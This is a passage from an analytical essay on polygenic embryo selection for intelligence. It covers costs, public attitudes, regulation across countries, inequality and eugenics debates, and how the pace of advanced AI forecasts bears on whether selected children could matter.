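Agarwal and Gaulé also found that contestants from poor countries published about a third less than equally successful ones from rich countries. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) estimated that innovation in the United States would quadruple if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from prosperous ones. That is an extrapolation, and real policies would achieve only part of it, but it is far larger than a 7 per cent increase in the number of people with an IQ above 145. For the next few decades, a government that wants more discoveries would probably get more of them by helping the able children it already has than by embryo selection.

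### Price and the burden of IVF

Herasight's most expensive package costs $50,000. A commenter under *The practical guide to superbabies* objects that customers who pay less get no IQ estimate, although adding one costs the company nothing once it has the embryo's DNA. If that is right, competition could bring the price down quickly. Haining, Savulescu and colleagues (2024), in *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, report arguments that market pressure will cut the cost of both IVF and the scores. They don't expect governments to pay for the scores soon, because public funding requires evidence of cost-effectiveness and many health systems already ration IVF.

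Even if the test were cheap, parents would still need IVF. If selection added 2 points per child, raising the mean IQ of one American birth cohort by one point would require 1.8 million selected children, half of all births. The United States performed 182,187 IVF cycles in 2019, according to figures that Ishii cites. The earlier estimate for a young couple who start IVF for selection and pay $10,000 for the test was $15,000 per IQ point. At that price, the total would be $54 billion a year. At British and American rates, roughly 2,000 women a year would also need hospital treatment for ovarian hyperstimulation.

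Gwern doubts that more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever use embryo selection, because IVF is so onerous. That looks like a generous upper limit for the present procedure. Laboratory-made eggs would remove the main reason for his limit, because women would no longer need hormone treatment or egg retrieval.

Doctors and other parents could also increase use. Raz, Halsband and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* that American doctors may offer the newest screening for fear that patients will sue them if they don't. They add that if selection becomes normal, parents may feel obliged to use it.

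### What people say they would do

Public approval of embryo selection varies widely with the survey question. According to a National Academies presentation, 28 per cent of Americans in 2004 approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence, compared with 68 per cent for avoiding a fatal childhood disease. *Iterated embryo selection* lists other surveys with approval as low as 13 per cent. For recent American surveys, Raz and colleagues report 30 per cent support for screening on non-medical traits, while Ishii writes that half of respondents accept selection for intelligence. Both figures are well below the 72 per cent that Raz and colleagues report for embryo screening in general.

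People who approve of the test wouldn't necessarily use it themselves. In *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025) copied an American survey and asked 458 people in Singapore in October 2023 whether they would. Respondents were to imagine that they were already having IVF, that the test was free and safe, that one person in ten was using it, and that it would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 university from 3 to 5 per cent.

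| | Singapore | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50% likely to use embryo selection | 58% | 38% |
| Average stated likelihood of using it | 57% | 43% |
| Consider it morally wrong | 20% | 17% |
| More than 50% likely to use a test preparation course | 78% | 68% |

The promised benefit was modest: a rise in the chance of university entry from 3 to 5 per cent. If entry depended on IQ alone, that would take a gain of about 3.5 points, which is within reach of a good IVF cycle today. If 38 per cent of American IVF births gained that much through selection, the national mean IQ would rise by less than 0.04 points.

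The survey left out the two largest obstacles, the price of the test and the need for IVF, so its figures are weak evidence of what fertile couples would do. In Singapore, respondents from households earning at least 10,000 Singapore dollars a month put their likelihood of using the test at 65 per cent on average, against 54 per cent for those from poorer households, even though the hypothetical test was free.

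Opinion could change quickly once people know healthy selected children. Shulman and Bostrom point to the history of IVF. In 1969, 18 per cent of Americans said they would use it if they were infertile. By August 1978, a month after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, the figure was 53 per cent, and 60 per cent approved of the procedure, according to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?*. Yet after nearly half a century of broad acceptance, IVF accounts for only 2.8 per cent of American births. Most people who approve of IVF have never needed it, and approval of embryo selection would not by itself give fertile couples a reason to go through IVF.

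### Professional bodies

In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised against polygenic screening, which it considers unproven. Ishii reports that the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology also does not support clinical use. According to Raz and colleagues, the German Ethics Council and the European Society of Human Genetics have called the practice "unproven" and "ethically problematic".

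Such opinions are not binding in the United States, so clinics can ignore them and keep operating. Ishii adds that the American society has endorsed testing embryos for single-gene diseases that begin in adulthood, which a clinic could cite to defend polygenic tests for late-onset disease. That argument would be much harder to extend to intelligence. The December 2025 statement may still matter, because it gives cautious doctors a reason to refuse and insurers a reason not to pay.

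### The law in six countries

The table combines the accounts by Ishii, Raz and colleagues, and Haining and colleagues. The cycle counts come from Ishii's list of ten countries, which leaves out Israel and Singapore.

| Country | IVF cycles, 2019 | Rules on testing embryos | Selection for intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 182,187 | No specific regulation | Allowed |
| Britain | 68,341 | Abnormalities and serious medical conditions | Unlawful |
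| Germany | 107,136 | Serious hereditary disease, or risk of stillbirth or miscarriage | Prohibited |
| Israel | Not listed | State-funded tests for disease; no explicit law on polygenic screening | Unclear |
| China | 1,121,510 | Single-gene, chromosomal and sex-linked disease, and congenital anomalies | Probably not permitted |
| Singapore | Not listed | Polygenic screening not permitted | Not permitted |

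The entry for China is based on Ishii's reading of national guidelines written before polygenic screening existed. At least one case of polygenic embryo selection has reportedly taken place there. Ishii describes selection in Germany as "probably not permitted", which is less categorical than the description by Raz and colleagues.

The United States is the only one of Ishii's ten countries where selection for intelligence is clearly allowed. It performed about 7 per cent of their combined IVF cycles and China performed 45 per cent, so a change in Chinese policy would affect far more births than any American decision. *Techno-natalism*, an article on countries with low birth rates, argues that governments which promote reproductive technology can gain an advantage over rivals. At present the advantage from selecting for intelligence would be tiny, based on the arithmetic above.

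The American market was still open in September 2026. That month, Ghirardi, Van Hootegem and Harden wrote in *Nature Human Behaviour* that screening embryos for behavioural traits "is no longer speculative", in an article linked from the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley’s tech elite want to make superbabies. They shouldn’t*. Rules in other countries may change. Germany and Italy once banned all genetic testing of embryos but later allowed it for serious disease, and Raz and colleagues think Israel might soon issue guidelines.

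### Embryo data across borders

A ban on testing is hard to enforce when the test is a calculation that a company can run anywhere. An embryo can stay in a London freezer while a company in California analyzes its data. Herasight's method makes this easier because the embryo data it needs come from a chromosome test that many clinics already run.

The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that couples in Britain were using their right under data protection law to obtain their embryos' raw data from the clinic, then sending it to an American company for ranking. British clinics are not allowed to select embryos on such a ranking, but a clinic can't easily know why a couple prefer one healthy embryo to another. It could remove the gain without controlling the data if it refused to let patients choose and transferred embryos in order of quality.

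Couples can also travel abroad for the whole treatment. Haining and colleagues warn that a strict ban in Singapore could lead to medical tourism that only the richest could afford. Sending a file is much cheaper than going abroad for treatment, so for couples already in IVF the main remaining cost would be the company's fee.

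## What harm could it do to society?

With today's average gain of about 2 IQ points, embryo selection would add very little to the advantages that rich children already have. With laboratory-made eggs and gains of 12 points or more, it could add a great deal. Stigma, pressure on parents and a revival of eugenic ideas depend less on the size of the gain, because they follow from what people believe about the scores. (Figures in this section are own calculations unless they come with a source.)

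### Inherited advantage

Rich parents can already buy their children better schooling and introduce them to useful contacts. A child who gains IQ points from selection can also pass some of them on, and the next generation can select again. Martschenko and Trejo, in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, warn that people who were selected as embryos might look for partners who were also selected. Noema quotes a partner at Founders Fund, which invests in Nucleus, as saying that in the future embryo selection would be "the trust fund".

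A simple model shows how far such an advantage could grow. Suppose a small group of families selects in every generation and gains *g* IQ points each time, while everyone else has children without selection. Both groups start with the same average genetic potential and raise their children in similar homes. If members of the selecting group are *D* points ahead on average, and their partners are *cD* points ahead, their children will be ahead by

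*D* × (1 + *c*)/2 + *g*

because each parent supplies half of a child's DNA. If group members choose partners at random from the whole population, *c* is close to 0. If they marry only each other, it is 1. *Modeling assortative mating and genetic similarities between partners, siblings, and in-laws* examined 26,681 Norwegian couples and estimated a genetic correlation of 0.37 between partners for education. The middle row of the table assumes that the same figure applies to IQ.

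| Partners of selected people | Gap after three generations, 2-point gain | Eventual limit | Gap after three generations, 12-point gain | Eventual limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random (*c* = 0) | 3.5 | 4 | 21 | 24 |
| As alike as Norwegian couples (*c* = 0.37) | 4.3 | 6.3 | 26 | 38 |
| Only from selecting families (*c* = 1) | 6 | None | 36 | None |

Families who kept selecting embryos would stay ahead by two to three times the gain per generation, even if many of them married outsiders. Joseph Henrich, who studies how genes and culture evolve together, told Noema that selection would have no lasting genetic consequences unless the wealthy married only among themselves. He is right that the gap couldn't grow forever otherwise, but it would last as long as those families kept selecting.

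For comparison, Astral Codex Ten's figures imply that Ivy League students average about 24 IQ points above the general population, because 6 points would close a quarter of the gap. With a 12-point gain and Norwegian marriage patterns, families that select embryos would be slightly more than 24 points ahead after three generations. With a 2-point gain, their lead would be less than a fifth of that size. Any gap would also add to existing sorting. *Genetic similarity between relatives provides evidence on the presence and history* found that genetic variants linked to education already cluster in extended families.

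### Falling prices, subsidies and bans

Alexander replies that the rich get every new technology first and the poor usually follow soon after. The first mobile phone cost about $12,000 in today's money, and a far better one now costs $50. The cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $100 million in 2000 to about $100. He expects IQ predictors to get cheaper, as medicines do when generic versions appear. A few groups already give predictors away, although these are much worse than the commercial ones.

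The model supports him on one point, because a head start fades once other families select too. If they began one generation later, with the same 12-point gain, the gap would fall from 12 points to 8 in the next generation and to under 6 in the one after.

The price of IVF is the harder problem. It is about $15,000 in America and has barely fallen in 25 years, as Alexander acknowledges. He thinks governments should pay for embryo selection because it would save them money on health care, but that argument applies to selection against disease, not selection for IQ. Cohn and colleagues think governments are unlikely to provide embryo selection for the foreseeable future, because budgets are limited and the benefit is in doubt.

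A ban could make access even less equal. Anomaly and Johnson, in *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*, argue that only the wealthiest could afford black-market prices or treatment abroad. Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, compares a ban with compulsory enhancement. He argues that both would limit parents' freedom for the sake of equality, but compulsion would at least bring the benefits to everyone. He wants neither for now and suggests subsidies. His comparison works badly for embryo selection, because forbidding a test intrudes much less than forcing a woman to have hormone injections and surgery.

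Even free selection would not benefit everyone equally, because the scores are less accurate for some ancestry groups. Herasight's intelligence score appears to be about two thirds as accurate in African American children as in European ones. If everyone in both groups used it and European families gained 2 IQ points, African American families would gain about 1.3. If European families gained 12 points, African American families would gain about 8, or 4 points less. Disease scores also differ in accuracy. According to Herasight figures cited by Astral Codex Ten, a European family with five embryos can cut the risk of diabetes by 47 per cent, and an African family by 29 per cent. Larger studies of other populations would narrow these differences, but if a government paid for selection today, white families would benefit more.

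### Competition between parents

Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, suggested that people would be interested in a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT. Martschenko and Trejo quote this as an example of good business sense. But MIT has a limited number of places, so each child who gets in because of embryo selection takes a place that another applicant would have had.

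Economists call something a positional good if its value depends on how much of it other people have. Bostrom's example is height. Taller men earn more, but if everybody grew two inches, nobody would be better off. Anomaly and Johnson contrast such goods with a healthy heart, which benefits its owner however healthy other people's hearts are.

Intelligence is a mixture. Let *p* be the part of an IQ point's value that comes from outranking other people, and *q* the part the child would keep if everyone else gained a point too, such as finding it easier to learn a language. Let *e* be the benefit to other people, for example through the child's taxes or inventions. Then

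value to the family = *p* + *q*

value to society = *q* + *e*

Society gains nothing from *p*, because one child's rise in rank is another child's fall.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is $12,000, *q* is $8,000 and *e* is $4,000. A family would pay up to $20,000 for a point that is worth $12,000 to society. If the test costs $10,000, the earlier estimate puts the cost of a point at about $15,000 for a fertile couple who start IVF for selection and $5,000 for a couple already having IVF. The fertile couple would buy it, and society would lose $3,000 per point. If the couple already having IVF bought it, both they and society would gain. With these numbers, universal use would be wasteful, but use by all couples already having IVF would not. If *e* were $8,000, universal use would be worthwhile.

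Nobody knows the numbers well enough to settle this. The studies of inventors and economic growth described earlier suggest that a person's higher ability benefits other people. Bostrom concludes that governments should encourage intelligence enhancement if its benefits to others outweigh the harm to competitors, and should not encourage purely positional traits such as height.

Competition could also push people who would rather avoid IVF into using it. If half of all children gained 2 IQ points, an unselected child of average ability would fall from the 50th to the 47th percentile. With a gain of 12 points, the child would fall to the 36th, and many parents would feel they had to join in. Women would bear most of the burden. Cohn and colleagues found only one feminist analysis among the 54 articles they reviewed. In it, Denbow and Spira object that polygenic screening makes individual women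 responsible, through their decisions, for the health of whole communities before they are even pregnant.

### National programmes and rivalry

Governments have tried to raise the intelligence of the next generation without genetic tests. In 1984 Singapore gave the children of graduate mothers priority for school places and offered money to poor women with little education if they were sterilised after one or two children. The school scheme was so unpopular that the government dropped it the following year.

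A government could be tempted to try again with embryo selection, particularly if a rival had started. Anomaly and Johnson note that national policies create incentives between countries as well as within them, and can make arms races better or worse. With current methods, though, a state would gain little. If it paid for selection in half of all births, the average IQ of all children born each year would rise by one point, and the first of them would start work about 20 years later. A rival might well fear a gain of 12 points per selected child, which would raise the average by 6 points and increase the number of people with an IQ above 145 more than fivefold.

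A government could also start such a programme because it overestimated what the scores can do. Its citizens would then face pressure or compulsion with almost no benefit. Henry Greely, an American bioethicist, told Noema that international regulation "with teeth" is almost impossible.

The choice of trait could do more harm than the rivalry. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom mentions that a state might select for obedience in everyone outside its ruling clan. His 2003 article raises a related danger, that parents might select for contentment and produce people who don't want anything better and who pass this on. Selection using a weak polygenic score could hardly do this, but large-scale gene editing might.

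### Many parents making the same choice

Private choices can change a population without any government plan. Noema gives two examples. Under China's one-child policy, so many couples preferred sons that the country now has over 30 million more men than women, although the policy did not tell couples which sex to choose. After Denmark began offering all pregnant women free screening for Down syndrome in 2004, the number of children born with the condition halved.

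Those tests gave parents near-certain answers about a single characteristic, whereas an embryo's genetic score predicts IQ only weakly. Even if every couple in a country selected for IQ, the spread of IQ scores would narrow only slightly. Cohn and colleagues call fears about lost diversity "theoretical and rather unrealistic", though this depends on how many people use screening.

Parents who rank embryos on overall disease risk may end up choosing more girls, because several common diseases affect more men than women. Companies could prevent this by comparing each embryo only with others of the same sex.

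### Is it eugenics?

The British scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In UC Davis' *Echoes of Eugenics*, the historian Emily Merchant says he believed that class and racial inequality came from inborn differences in ability that education could not overcome. American states later sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. No one could read a genome then, so the harm did not depend on accurate genetic predictions.

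Gusev, in *What is eugenics?* (2026), calls a policy eugenic if it both aims to improve the genetic stock of future generations and uses stigma or force to stop supposedly inferior people from having children. A couple who choose between their own embryos normally do neither. Selection can even lead people with a serious family illness to have a child they would otherwise have avoided having. Bostrom argues that the worst crimes of the eugenics movement would not have happened if parents had made their own choices. An article from the Institute of Art and Ideas defends polygenic scores as long as parents stay in control and the aim is the child's well-being.

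People can be pressured into reproductive choices without being forced. The physicist William Shockley, for example, proposed paying people to be sterilised, with larger payments for those with lower IQs. A poor person might have found the money hard to refuse.

Gusev thinks embryo selection itself is usually harmless but accuses Herasight of promoting eugenics. He says an ethics paper from the company stigmatises parents who don't screen. He also criticises *Defending eugenics*, a 2018 article by Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, which he reads as proposing that the state license parents partly on genetic grounds. Anomaly has answered Gusev in a detailed comment, and told The College Fix that Herasight does not want to promote its test as something everyone should use or to see states require it.

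Some scholars think removing coercion is not enough. Cohn and colleagues describe the view that the real wrong of eugenics was the belief that some lives are worth more than others. Disability scholars make a related argument, called the expressivist objection, that parents who reject embryos because of a condition send a message about the value of people who live with it. Ranking embryos by IQ scores could send that message to people with intellectual disabilities, even though the scores miss the rare mutations that cause many of these disabilities.

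Defenders answer that wanting to prevent a condition implies no disrespect for people who have it. Pregnant women take folic acid to prevent spina bifida, and few people find that insulting. But folic acid protects a particular child, while selection decides which child will exist. Critics add that a practice can stigmatise people whatever the parents intend. Bostrom hoped that genetic explanations would lead to kinder treatment, because people would stop blaming the disabled for their disabilities. But Cohn and colleagues quote a review which found that biological explanations of psychiatric conditions had not reduced social exclusion.

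### Should parents choose the best child?

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that couples have a moral duty to choose, from all the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. He calls this principle procreative beneficence. He does not mean it as a legal duty, and a later article he co-wrote, quoted by Cohn and colleagues, rejects any government interference in reproductive decisions.

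Anomaly and Johnson illustrate a supporting argument, Bostrom and Toby Ord's "reversal test", with three embryos that differ only in expected intelligence. One is below average, one average and one above. Parents who pick the average embryo are rejecting higher intelligence as well as lower, and they should be able to explain why average is best. If they can't, they may just prefer what they are used to.

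The test works only if everything else is equal. It doesn't account for the cost of creating the embryos, and Savulescu seems to accept this limit. A 2022 article he co-wrote, also quoted by Cohn and colleagues, said that fertility treatment seemed counterproductive if undertaken only to slightly lower the risk of late-onset disease. It is also unclear how much a higher IQ improves a life. In Herasight's own sibling data, higher scores were associated with better self-rated health but not with greater happiness. Savulescu's principle therefore gives parents a clearer reason to avoid serious disease than to select for IQ.

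Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, rejects the attitude behind the principle. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he argues that parents should accept children as gifts and not treat them as products of the parents' will. He also fears that solidarity would weaken. Successful people have a reason to help others when they see their own talents as luck, and they may lose that reason if talent becomes something that responsible parents arrange.

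Parents who use today's scores control very little, so Sandel's worry about parental control is stronger for editing than for selection. His worry about solidarity applies even if the scores are inaccurate, because taxpayers could become less willing to help a struggling child if they believed the parents should have chosen better.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a different objection to the principle in *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011). Which child will have the best life depends partly on other people's prejudices, so in a racist society, following the principle seems to require parents to choose the child with lighter skin. The principle also seems to lead all parents toward similar choices, and if the benefits are large enough, the state has a reason to push parents toward those choices too. Sparrow concludes that the new eugenics is closer to the old kind than its defenders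 admit.

Defenders can reply that procreative beneficence is one moral reason among several, and that the harm of reinforcing racism can outweigh it. This reply answers the skin-colour example, but it also means parents can't decide by asking only what is best for their child.

### Beliefs about genes and class

Merchant fears that embryo selection will persuade people that poverty and racial inequality are mainly genetic. Parents would then spend money on their own child's DNA and lose interest in public investment that helps everyone. She does not expect a genetic divide, because she thinks the evidence suggests that embryo selection doesn't work.

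Her evidence comes from a polygenic score that explains about 15 per cent of the variance in education among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. Herasight's intelligence score performs considerably better within families, so she seems too harsh on the technology. Her fear about its effect on politics could still be right.

*The Bell Curve Revisited* shows how such a belief could influence policy. *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book by Herrnstein and Murray, argued that Americans had sorted themselves into classes by genetic endowment. If that were true, policies to promote equal opportunity would be counterproductive, at least in economic terms, because people would already hold positions that suited their abilities.

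The advertising, including Nucleus's subway banners, encourages a simple view of genes. Noema describes an image of the company's app that lists "IQ: +2 points" alongside height and eye colour. Gusev complains that geneticists spent a decade warning against this kind of individual prediction, then said little when companies began to sell it.

Martschenko and Trejo fear that people born without selection will face lower expectations and discrimination. A school or employer would have almost no factual basis for treating them differently. If selection adds 2 IQ points, a selected person has a higher IQ than an unselected stranger from a similar family only about 54 per cent of the time. More accurate polygenic scores would not remove the risk of discrimination, and might increase it by giving the prejudice some factual basis.

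These critics argue mainly from history rather than from measurements of how the advertising affects people. Researchers could test this effect now by showing the adverts to a random half of a survey sample and then asking everyone about school funding and the causes of poverty.

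## Could selected children grow up before advanced AI arrives?

A child born in 2027 after embryo selection will be 25 in 2052. If that child becomes a scientist, their most important work will probably come in the late 2050s or the 2060s. Most current forecasts put AI that can match human experts well before then. Selected people could influence how such AI is built only if the latest forecasts are right, progress stalls, or governments halt it for decades. (Ages, gaps and head counts in this section are own calculations unless they come with a source.)

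### From embryo to researcher

Aurea, the first child from a polygenically screened embryo, was born in 2020 and will be 25 in 2045, but her parents had no IQ estimates for their embryos. The IQ estimates now on sale became available in mid-2025, so the first children selected with them were born in 2026 at the earliest. A couple who start IVF at the end of 2026 could have a child in late 2027.

Few scientists do their best work at 25. Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors of the twentieth century produced 42 per cent of their great achievements in their thirties and 30 per cent in their forties. Those at the end of the century started innovative work about eight years later than those at its beginning, probably because they had more to learn first. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age dynamics in scientific creativity*, found that by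 2000, prizewinning work before the age of 30 had almost disappeared in physics, chemistry and medicine.

People may start making important contributions younger in AI research than in other fields. Ilya Sutskever was in his mid-twenties in 2012, when he and two colleagues built AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in deep learning. So 25 is a reasonable age for the earliest contributions and 40 for the middle of a career. A child born in 2027 will reach those ages in 2052 and 2067.

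There will also be few selected children at first. Suppose 1,000 are born in 2027, and each gains the 2 IQ points that a realistic IVF cycle offers. If their parents are of average ability, selection will add less than one person with an IQ above 145 to the researchers of 2052. If the children would have averaged 110 without selection, it will add about four.

Wide use would take longer. IVF has taken almost half a century to reach 2.8 per cent of American births. If 300 American children a year are now born after selection for IQ, and that number doubles every two years, it would match today's total of IVF births, about 100,000 a year, in 2043. Children born that year would turn 25 in 2068, and they would include only about 70 extra people with IQs above 145, as calculated earlier.

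Public attitudes may not be the main obstacle. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which 61 per cent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Many couples already paying for IVF could also afford the test, since Nucleus charges about $6,000, according to ABP Live's *Can IVF Screening Predict A Child’s IQ Before Birth?* But a fertile couple would still have to go through IVF to use it.

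### What the AI forecasts predict

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. One milestone its members forecast is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August a third member, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. He had lowered the forecasting model's figures of 70 and nearly 90 per cent because they seemed too confident.

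In November the group moved its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

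Other forecasts cover broader abilities. In July 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To count, a single system must pass a long Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car, so the forecast depends partly on progress in robotics.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median chance of 80 per cent. If the experts' date means a 50 per cent chance by 2050 under that assumption, the overall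 chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent, so the median date without the assumption would be later.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people as 2042. Their median date for when AI could automate every occupation was 2098. The two answers are 56 years apart, even though an AI that could do every task could presumably do every job.

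| Forecast | Event | Median or expected date | Age of a child born in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About 1 |
| Lifland, April | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | About 3 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 | About 5 |
| AI Impacts, surveyed in 2024 | Every task | 2042 | 15 |
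| Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed in spring 2026 | Nearly all mental work, if before 2100 | 2050 | 23 |
| AI Impacts, surveyed in 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | 71 |

The dates in the table can't be averaged because they refer to different events under different conditions. An AI company could automate its programming years before any machine can build a model car. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an event will be technically feasible, so a person could accept its dates and still expect governments to delay the event.

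For embryo selection, the relevant deadline is the last date at which human researchers can still affect how advanced AI turns out. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* calls a similar moment the "Point of No Return" and lists it separately from the arrival of any particular AI system. The deadline could come soon after AI takes over AI research, or much later if people keep control. Of the milestones in the table, a superhuman AI researcher is probably the best guide to the deadline, because such a system would compete directly with the work a selected child might do.

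### Which forecasts to believe

The AI Futures Project's latest change rests largely on one report. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speedup due to AI. Lifland and his colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speedup that large less than a 4 per cent chance by November. Since the forecast changed so much because of one estimate, it could change back. The blogger thezvi accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

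Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence for slower AI progress by comparing forecasts based on benchmark tests with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Real research tasks are messier than test problems, and the tasks that AI completes reliably at OpenAI are much shorter than the forecasts implied. This gap widened between June and October 2026.

But forecasters who expect advanced AI to arrive late have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and allowing six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have worked well. Eighteen months of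 results can't show what will happen by 2050, but they are a reason to discount the Forecasting Research Institute's medians somewhat, since these come from the same kinds of forecaster.

Naam's evidence would not be enough to support the case for selection either, because it suggests that AI progress will be slower, not that it will stall. For the Metaculus date to move from 2032 to 2052, AI would have to advance for 25 years at less than a quarter of the pace those forecasters expect.

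### How long a halt would have to last

If AI would otherwise arrive in year *T*, and selected children born in year *B* need to reach age *a* first, then

delay needed = *B* + *a* − *T*

| Selected people | AI otherwise in 2027 | 2032 | 2042 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born 2027, aged 25 | 25 years | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Born 2027, aged 40 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 17 |
| Born 2043, aged 25 | 41 | 36 | 26 | 18 |
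| Born 2043, aged 40 | 56 | 51 | 41 | 33 |

The bottom two rows use the invented growth rate from above, under which all of today's IVF births would involve selection by 2043.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). A delay of that length would give selected children time to grow up only if advanced AI were otherwise due in about 2050, and even then only the first few would be starting their careers.

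Others want a longer pause. Lifland and his colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and for the agreement they point to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July. A child born in 2027 will be 13 in 2040. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until developers are much better at securing AI systems and making them do what people intend. That pause would have no fixed end and could last 25 years if the technical problems proved hard enough.

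Restraint on that scale has some precedent. Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the 30 years since Dolly the sheep was born. But hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, whereas companies and governments have strong reasons to want better AI. An agreement would also have to hold through several changes of government in every major country.

### How the timing looked in 2014

In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom considered the effects of embryo selection over the next 50 years, to 2064. That was a sensible period at the time. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013, in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median was 2061, according to Portfolio. If selection for intelligence had begun in 2016, the first children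 would have been 45 in 2061 and would already have done much of their best work.

Since then, the median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys has moved 19 years earlier, and parents couldn't openly buy an IQ estimate until 2025. A child born in 2027 will be 15 in 2042, the latest median, and 37 in 2064, when Shulman and Bostrom's 50-year period ends. Their estimate that selection alone would have modest effects may still be right about the genetics. It is much less certain that human ability will remain a major input to scientific progress for the whole period, which is why they thought the effects mattered.

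### Stronger methods and faster biology

IVG and gene editing could make the gain larger, but children born using them would grow up later, because neither is ready for use in people. If the first child from a laboratory-made egg is born in 2033, the median forecast cited earlier, that child will turn 25 in 2058. Henry Greely expects routine use of such eggs to take much longer. *The next sexual revolution will happen in a lab, not a bed*, in Maclean's, reports a forecast from his 2016 book, *The End of Sex*, that within 20 to 40 years couples will choose from perhaps 100 cheaply made embryos. The first of those children would turn 25 between 2061 and 2081. In an article that The Aquila Report reprinted as *In 20 to 40 years, most Americans won't have sex to reproduce*, Greely suggests about 30 years, allowing for safety testing and regulatory approval.

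Waiting would allow a larger effect. Among 1,000 children of average parents, a gain of 12 IQ points would add about 12 people with an IQ above 145, while a gain of 2 points would add less than one. Repeated selection in the laboratory, the subject of Sparrow's *In vitro eugenics* (2013), could add more. Embryos would not have to grow up before the next generation was created, but the children eventually born would still need time to reach adulthood.

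Only treatments for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. A treatment that entered trials now and took ten years to reach patients could help trained researchers in 2036, before the later AI dates in the table but after the earlier ones. No treatment has yet raised a healthy adult's IQ, so meeting even that date would require a new discovery.

AI might speed up the biology by helping to find causal variants, design safer gene editors and work out how to mature human eggs. Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Visscher and colleagues thought that editing tens or hundreds of variants might be possible in about 30 years. If AI made that work ten times faster from 2030, editing would be ready in 2033 and the first edited children would be 25 in 2058. Growing up would take 25 of those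 28 years, so even faster research could save at most three more.

Laboratory work may also be hard to speed up. Inc. Russia (2026), a business news site, notes that AI can't shorten the experiments that biologists have to run. Biologists could run more experiments at once and waste fewer, but human eggs take months to mature, and a safety study that follows children to age ten takes ten years. With better teaching through AI, a gifted student might start research at 20 instead of 25, but most of the gap would remain.

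If AI does transform biology this quickly, it will probably already be able to do much of the research that selected people were supposed to do. Large genetic gains in intelligence would then result from advanced AI and arrive a generation after it. The first people to benefit might be adults who take a treatment that AI helped discover.

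## Would it be better for enhanced people to come before advanced AI?

Enhanced people would make advanced AI safer if they arrived first and sped up research on controlling it more than research on building it. Embryo selection as companies now sell it is too weak to do that, even if AI waited for the children to grow up. Gains of 30 IQ points or more might be enough, but only if governments held AI back or progress stalled for decades. (Figures in this section are own calculations unless they come with a source.)

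### The order in which technologies arrive

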